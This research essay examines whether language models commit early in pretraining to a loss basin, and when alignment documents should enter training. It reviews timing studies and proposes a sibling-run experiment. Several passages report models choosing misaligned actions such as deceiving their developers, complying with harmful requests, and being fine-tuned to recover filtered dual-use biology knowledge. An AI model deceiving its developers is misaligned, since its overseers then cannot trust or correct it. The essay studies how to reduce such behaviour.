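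The post, written in about two hours, presents its argument as speculation that experiments could test, and warns that a high enough learning rate can push any model into another basin. The second step has since become harder to defend. In the work of Juneja and colleagues, RoBERTa's copies form no clear clusters, but the barriers between them are about as large as those between BERT's copies, so they are not well connected. The MultiBERTs still gave large barriers after about 100 passes through their data. The OLMo result also goes against the post's prediction that small models trained on more text should fine-tune more consistently, since 3 trillion tokens is a very long run for a model of that size.

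The conclusion could still be true. If copies of well-trained models do differ more, fine-tuning the largest models might be path dependent for the opposite reason to the one the post gives.

### What carries over to pretraining

The BERT experiments give the clearest evidence that a barrier in a language model's loss can mark a difference in how models generalize. The clusters came from MNLI loss alone, yet they separated models with very different HANS scores. This is a good reason to test pretraining siblings on diagnostic sets whenever a barrier separates them, since the results might show how the siblings behave differently.

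The split may not occur in pretraining. MNLI covers one kind of task, and few of its training examples contradict a rule based on shared words, so two rules can reach nearly the same loss. Ordinary text is far more varied. A rule that fails in some contexts raises the loss slightly whenever those contexts appear, and over trillions of tokens training has many chances to correct it. Some rules can still fit about equally well, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where models with different seeds learned different ways to form questions.

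Competing rules would also be harder to detect from a pretraining barrier, because averaging over all tokens hides rare differences in loss, just as it does in divergence. If a rule affects one token in 10,000, and blending two siblings that follow different rules adds 2 nats to the loss on those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.0002 nats, a hundredth of the 0.02-nat threshold. Researchers should therefore also measure the barrier on diagnostic sentences, like the earlier one about the keys to the cabinet.

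BERT's fine-tuned copies might all lie in one basin of the pretraining loss, even though barriers in the MNLI loss separate them into clusters. The clusters therefore don't show that pretraining failed to commit BERT to a basin. Decoder-only models make this easy to check, because they can keep their original output layer during fine-tuning. A researcher could fine-tune many copies on a task with two competing rules, then measure both the task loss and the loss on ordinary text along the straight lines between the copies' weights. A barrier in the task loss alone would mean that the copies had separated within a single pretraining basin.

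## What would early commitment mean for when to intervene in pretraining for alignment?

Developers can add text about good AI behaviour to pretraining, or keep harmful text out of it. If a model commits early in pretraining to the solution it ends with, when they do this could matter a great deal.

Researchers intervened in pretraining for alignment before they studied when to do so. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored pretraining text by how well it matched human preferences, then trained models to predict the text given its score. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. They recommended using human preferences from the start of training. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), follow-up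 work also reduced toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining text, so labelling all of it may not be necessary.

The argument from early commitment goes like this:

1. The way a finished model behaves in situations that matter for alignment depends on the basin its training ends in.
2. Pretraining fixes that basin early.
3. Developers who want to influence this behaviour must therefore filter the data, or add documents to it, early in pretraining.

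The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a run that no longer responds to the order of its text may still respond to new content. The conclusion also assumes that early documents can steer a run towards a better basin, and that later ones can't change a model's behaviour much within the basin it has reached.

The claim that alignment data must come early is much stronger than the claim that it works better early. Let $D(k)$ be the number of tokens of alignment text that developers need to insert at step $k$ to produce a given change in the finished assistant. Early intervention is more efficient if $D(k)$ rises during training. Late intervention is impossible only if, past some step, no practical amount of text is enough. Suppose a developer needs 1 billion tokens near the start of a 15-trillion-token run, or 3 billion near the end. Intervening late takes three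 times as much text, but that is still only 0.02% of the run, and the developer can revise the documents and try again without repeating pretraining.

### Does alignment depend on the basin?

The clearest link between basins and behaviour comes from fine-tuned copies of BERT. Copies separated by a loss barrier relied on different rules about sentence meaning. Nobody has shown a similar link for honesty, refusals or the aims a model pursues.

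An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the motives behind a model's choices can change long after pretraining. The team continued pretraining finished base models, with up to 110 billion parameters, on documents about a fictional shipping world. Some described dispatchers who follow a charter when they assign crews, and others described dispatchers who maximize profit. After general instruction training, the team fine-tuned each model on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

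When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions with ones that favoured profit, and the rate fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on the profit documents went from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46%.

Late data changed the behaviour, so either pretraining had not committed the model to its first basin, or the basin did not determine its motive. The evidence is limited to a simple, invented task, and most settings had only one training run. A habit such as honesty, which comes up in many contexts in ordinary text, may be harder to change than a preference between two kinds of crew.

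The same experiments are evidence against relying on late documents alone. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in fine-tuning. The documents raised the largest model's compliance with those clauses from 19% to only 53%. Baines and colleagues also review conflicting results from the large developers. At OpenAI, the effects of such documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, while at Anthropic some survived reinforcement learning.

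### Are the relevant traits fixed early?

Some representations of character form very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy. Each direction is the average activity during text that shows the trait minus the average during text that shows its opposite. Adding the direction to the model's activity strengthens the trait. They could extract usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions still steered the final assistant.

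This supports early commitment less than it seems to, because a model needs some representation of malice to predict stories about villains, so every run probably develops one, whichever basin it ends in. The directions also kept changing. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, well above the roughly 0 expected for unrelated directions but far below the 1 of identical ones. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. How strongly the assistant expressed malice or sycophancy changed late, mostly when post-training taught it to prefer some answers over others.

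Studies of data order give mixed evidence on how long the effects of early training last. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in different orders. They compared a random order with sorting the text by word frequency, by the age at which people learn its words, and by the variety of its verbs. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points, averaged over models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at least", by about 14 points.

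The order therefore affected particular skills even though every model had trained on the same text by the end. The effects on training stability shrank as models got larger and were small at 410 million parameters, and the gain in question grammar had disappeared at that size. But sorting changes which text comes last as well as which comes first. Reversing the verb ordering removed much of its benefit, and the experiment can't distinguish whether this is because varied verbs help most late in training or because simple text helps most early.

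The effect of an early training phase can be unreliable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, August 2026) trained models for 500 steps on artificial languages made of matching brackets, then for 10,000 steps on one of six natural languages. Earlier work had reported that starting this way could reduce the training text needed by a third. For the smallest models, the study tested 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer, each with three random seeds. The bracket phase helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations, hurt with all three in 6, and helped with some seeds but hurt with others in the remaining 22.

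These models trained on only about 655 million tokens of natural language, so the instability may fade in longer runs. Still, a study that trains one model for each insertion time, as the experiments on alignment data do, could easily rank the times wrongly.

### Three experiments on timing

Three papers vary when alignment-relevant data enters pretraining: *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026), *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026).

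| Study | Model and pretraining | Added data | Timing | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | Rewritten harmful text, refusals, warning tags | From 0%, 20% or 60% of the run until the end, or never | Chat and safety examples, then a test with one pass through maths problems |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Synthetic documents about AIs that behave well | Throughout, in the last 9%, or in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens | 2.15 million conversations, then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers |
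| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens; 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | First-person comments on web pages, based on a written list of values | Throughout, only in the final stage, or both | 300,000 conversations in the same style as the comments |

Sam and colleagues used data from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which rewrote unsafe web text to explain its risks, producing over 100 billion tokens. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, the safest models before and after chat training were those whose safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through the run. After further training on maths problems, which tends to erode refusals, starting at 20% worked best. Starting from the beginning was best only with a special decoding method that uses warning tags to discard risky continuations.

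If the first fifth of training had fixed how these models respond to harmful requests, waiting until 20% to intervene should have made them less safe. But the models that waited had trained on filtered, safe text until then, so the experiment doesn't show whether early exposure to harmful text does lasting damage. Intervening earlier also meant using more safety data. Sam and colleagues point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

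Tice and colleagues tested whether models choose a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers, in two-option scenarios. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose it 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training lowered this to 9%, while filtering out text about AI lowered it to 31%. Adding the documents late changed the base models even more. After post-training, the model given the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, and the model given them only in an extra stage at the end chose it 15.2% of the time. With one run for each, the two-point gap could be chance.

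The late model also achieved this with about 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic text instead of 5.5 billion. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a simple view of early commitment. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices to 51%, but after post-training that model was less misaligned than the ordinary one.

Minder and colleagues found a much larger advantage for starting early. Their comments made up only about 2.7 billion tokens of the larger run. The early and late models had identical post-training and trained on the same comments, which removes the difference in quantity that complicates the other two studies. On moral dilemmas that the training data did not target, the early model chose risky actions less often than the late one, by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. On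 difficult questions about the list of values, the early model led by about 7 points at the smaller scale and 14 at the larger. Late comments worked as well as early ones or slightly better for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

This is the best evidence so far that some alignment-relevant behaviour benefits from early data. However, the late comments arrived during the cooldown, when the learning rate falls, so they may have had less effect because the model's updates were smaller rather than because it had committed. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again before their late stage, which might help explain why late data worked better for them. Their documents also described situations close to those in the test, although the benefit of adding them throughout training carried over to questions on other source material.

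The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on the post-training conversations matching the style of the pretraining comments. When the conversations used the original answers from standard datasets, the early data gave little extra benefit. Later training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all the models, but those given the early data kept their lead.

In all three studies, "early" means "from early on", because the early models kept receiving the data until the end of pretraining. If early data matters because it selects a basin, data confined to the first tenth of the run should produce most of the effect, but none of these comparisons tests that. They also don't measure loss barriers, so they can't connect any change in behaviour to a change of basin.

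A researcher could check part of that connection in minutes by measuring the barrier between two of Tice and colleagues' finished base models, which are public. One is their ordinary model and the other received documents in the last 9% of training, and the two share a checkpoint after 500 billion tokens. If the barrier were near zero, the documents would have greatly reduced misaligned choices without moving the model out of its basin. That would be strong evidence against the first premise for this behaviour.

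### More efficient, or only possible early?

Research on other kinds of data more often favours an early start. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained models on abstract data before, during or after language pretraining, with matched budgets. The abstract data improved later question answering most when it came first, less when it came in the middle, and not at all on average when it came last, even at the best learning rate tested. This comes close to showing that a late start can't work, but abstract data helps by preparing a model to learn language, which has to happen first, and documents about honesty don't obviously work that way.

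Adding more of a type of data may not make up for adding it late. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) added code to pretraining as 10% of the mix after 42 billion tokens, 20% after 63 billion, or 30% after 84 billion. Results got worse with each delay despite the higher share. The paper suggests that the model may have become less able to adapt. But the higher shares could themselves have done harm, since the paper also found that high shares were harmful late in training. The comparison therefore isn't a clean test of how much late data a model needs.

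What a model learns from data seen early may also last longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed some post-training data into the pretraining of 135-million-parameter models. In all four training pipelines it tested, the models forgot less of that data during later fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites similar findings from safety research, in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that a late start must fail. A developer could also repeat the data after each later stage. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry training, every model recovered most of its lost alignment.

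Image networks are a clearer example of early damage that later training doesn't repair. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on degraded data and then on clean data for 160 epochs. These classifiers ended with lower accuracy than ones trained only on clean data. Starting with just 1,000 clean images also did lasting harm. The result shows that a long period of training on good data does not always undo the effects of a bad start, although a language model that spends its first trillion tokens on ordinary web text is not deprived in the same sense.

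Filtering out dangerous knowledge is a different case, because a model can learn a fact whenever the text containing it appears. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which were trained on 550 billion tokens with no instruction training afterwards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text meant to restore the knowledge. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

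This doesn't prove that the models had committed to ignorance, because the attackers' text amounted to only about 0.05% of the pretraining run, and a model may need more than that to learn a technical subject. If developers stopped filtering a tenth of the way through, the remaining 90% of the run would contain far more biology than the attackers used. Early commitment would therefore give them no reason to relax the filter later. It would be useful to compare models filtered only in the first half of training with models filtered only in the second, but that comparison is missing.

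### Why late data has an advantage

A model usually remembers recent text better than text from long ago, so a simple comparison of early and late insertion is biased towards late. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, explain part of this through AdamW's weight decay, which at every step also shrinks the contribution of all earlier updates. The share of update $i$ in the final weights is

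$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $T$ is the last step. Take a run of 100,000 steps with a constant learning rate and $\eta\lambda=1/20{,}000$. An update at step 85,000 keeps 47% of the weight it had when the optimizer made it. One at step 5,000 keeps 0.9%, about 55 times less.

The end of pretraining is not always the best time to add alignment documents, because their effect also depends on the learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and put the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into a different tenth of each run. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the code helped most if it was placed just before the drop. Alignment documents added late can therefore seem more effective than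 they are because they are recent, or less effective because the learning rate is low.

Both biases disappear if every model gets the same amount of training after the insertion, at the same learning rate. In the example above, with 20,000 more steps, updates from either insertion point would keep 37% of their weight. The influence of the early documents may still fade faster if the model is changing quickly early in training, as Bergsma and colleagues' results suggest, but that is a real effect of the model's state and part of what the experiment should measure.

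### The decisive experiment

A suitable test would insert the same documents at several points in one trunk, following the earlier protocol for sibling runs. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it could look like this:

1. Train a trunk at a constant learning rate and save its full training state after 5, 25, 100, 250 and 450 billion tokens.
2. Start four siblings from each point and train them for 10 billion tokens. For two of them, 1 billion of those tokens are alignment documents. The other two receive 1 billion tokens of synthetic documents on neutral subjects instead.
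3. Train all four for another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, with no alignment documents.
4. Anneal them over 10 billion tokens and apply identical post-training.
5. Test their behaviour, and measure the loss barriers between them before post-training.

If $M$ is the share of misaligned choices, the effect of inserting documents at step $k$ is

$$E(k)=\overline{M}_{\text{untreated}}(k)-\overline{M}_{\text{treated}}(k).$$

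Each insertion point needs its own untreated siblings because runs that branch later finish with more training, which alone may change their behavior. Comparing the two untreated siblings also shows how much $M$ varies by chance. If the untreated siblings share a basin, the barriers show whether the documents moved a run into a different one.

At 40% utilization, this takes about 20,500 H100-hours per trunk, including the trunk itself. That is about as much computing time as one pretraining run by Tice and colleagues, who report around 20,000 H100-hours for each. Three trunks would cost roughly $92,000 to $184,000 at the rental prices used earlier, not counting post-training. Minder and colleagues have released their data and pretraining checkpoints, so another group could branch from their ordinary run if that group can restore the optimizer's state.

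Two additions would make the results easier to act on. The first is to anneal copies after 10 and 30 billion tokens of further training, which would show how fast the effect fades and add about a sixth to the siblings' compute. The second is to repeat the latest insertion with 3 and 10 billion tokens of documents, which would show whether a larger dose can make up for a late start. The larger doses need longer insertion windows, with matching untreated siblings.

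Continuous intervention needs a separate comparison, because documents spread over a whole run include some the model saw recently. Three models could start from the same weights and train on 500 billion tokens each, with the same billion tokens of documents placed in the first tenth, in the last tenth before annealing, or evenly throughout. Each run would take about 3,600 H100-hours. Unlike the equal-training design, which tests whether the state of the model matters, this comparison tests which placement a developer should use in practice.

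| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Early documents have a lasting effect, while late ones have almost none even at ten times the dose | Early intervention, and the claim that late is too late |
| Early documents have a larger effect, but a few times as many late ones match it | Early intervention for efficiency, with late intervention still practical |
| Late documents have an equal or larger effect after equal further training | Late intervention, which is easier to revise |
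| The effect fades to the noise floor wherever the documents go | Continuous intervention, or repetition near the end and during post-training |
| Spreading the documents evenly beats placing them all early or all late | Continuous intervention |

Only the first result would support the argument's full conclusion, and only if the barriers showed that early documents change the basin. If early documents had a lasting effect but there was no barrier between treated and untreated siblings, developers would still have a reason to start early, but it would be unrelated to basins.

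Researchers should apply the table to each behaviour separately, since Minder and colleagues' work already points to early data for values and late data for resistance to jailbreaks. They should also repeat the comparison with at least two kinds of post-training, since one kind may hide an effect that another reveals.
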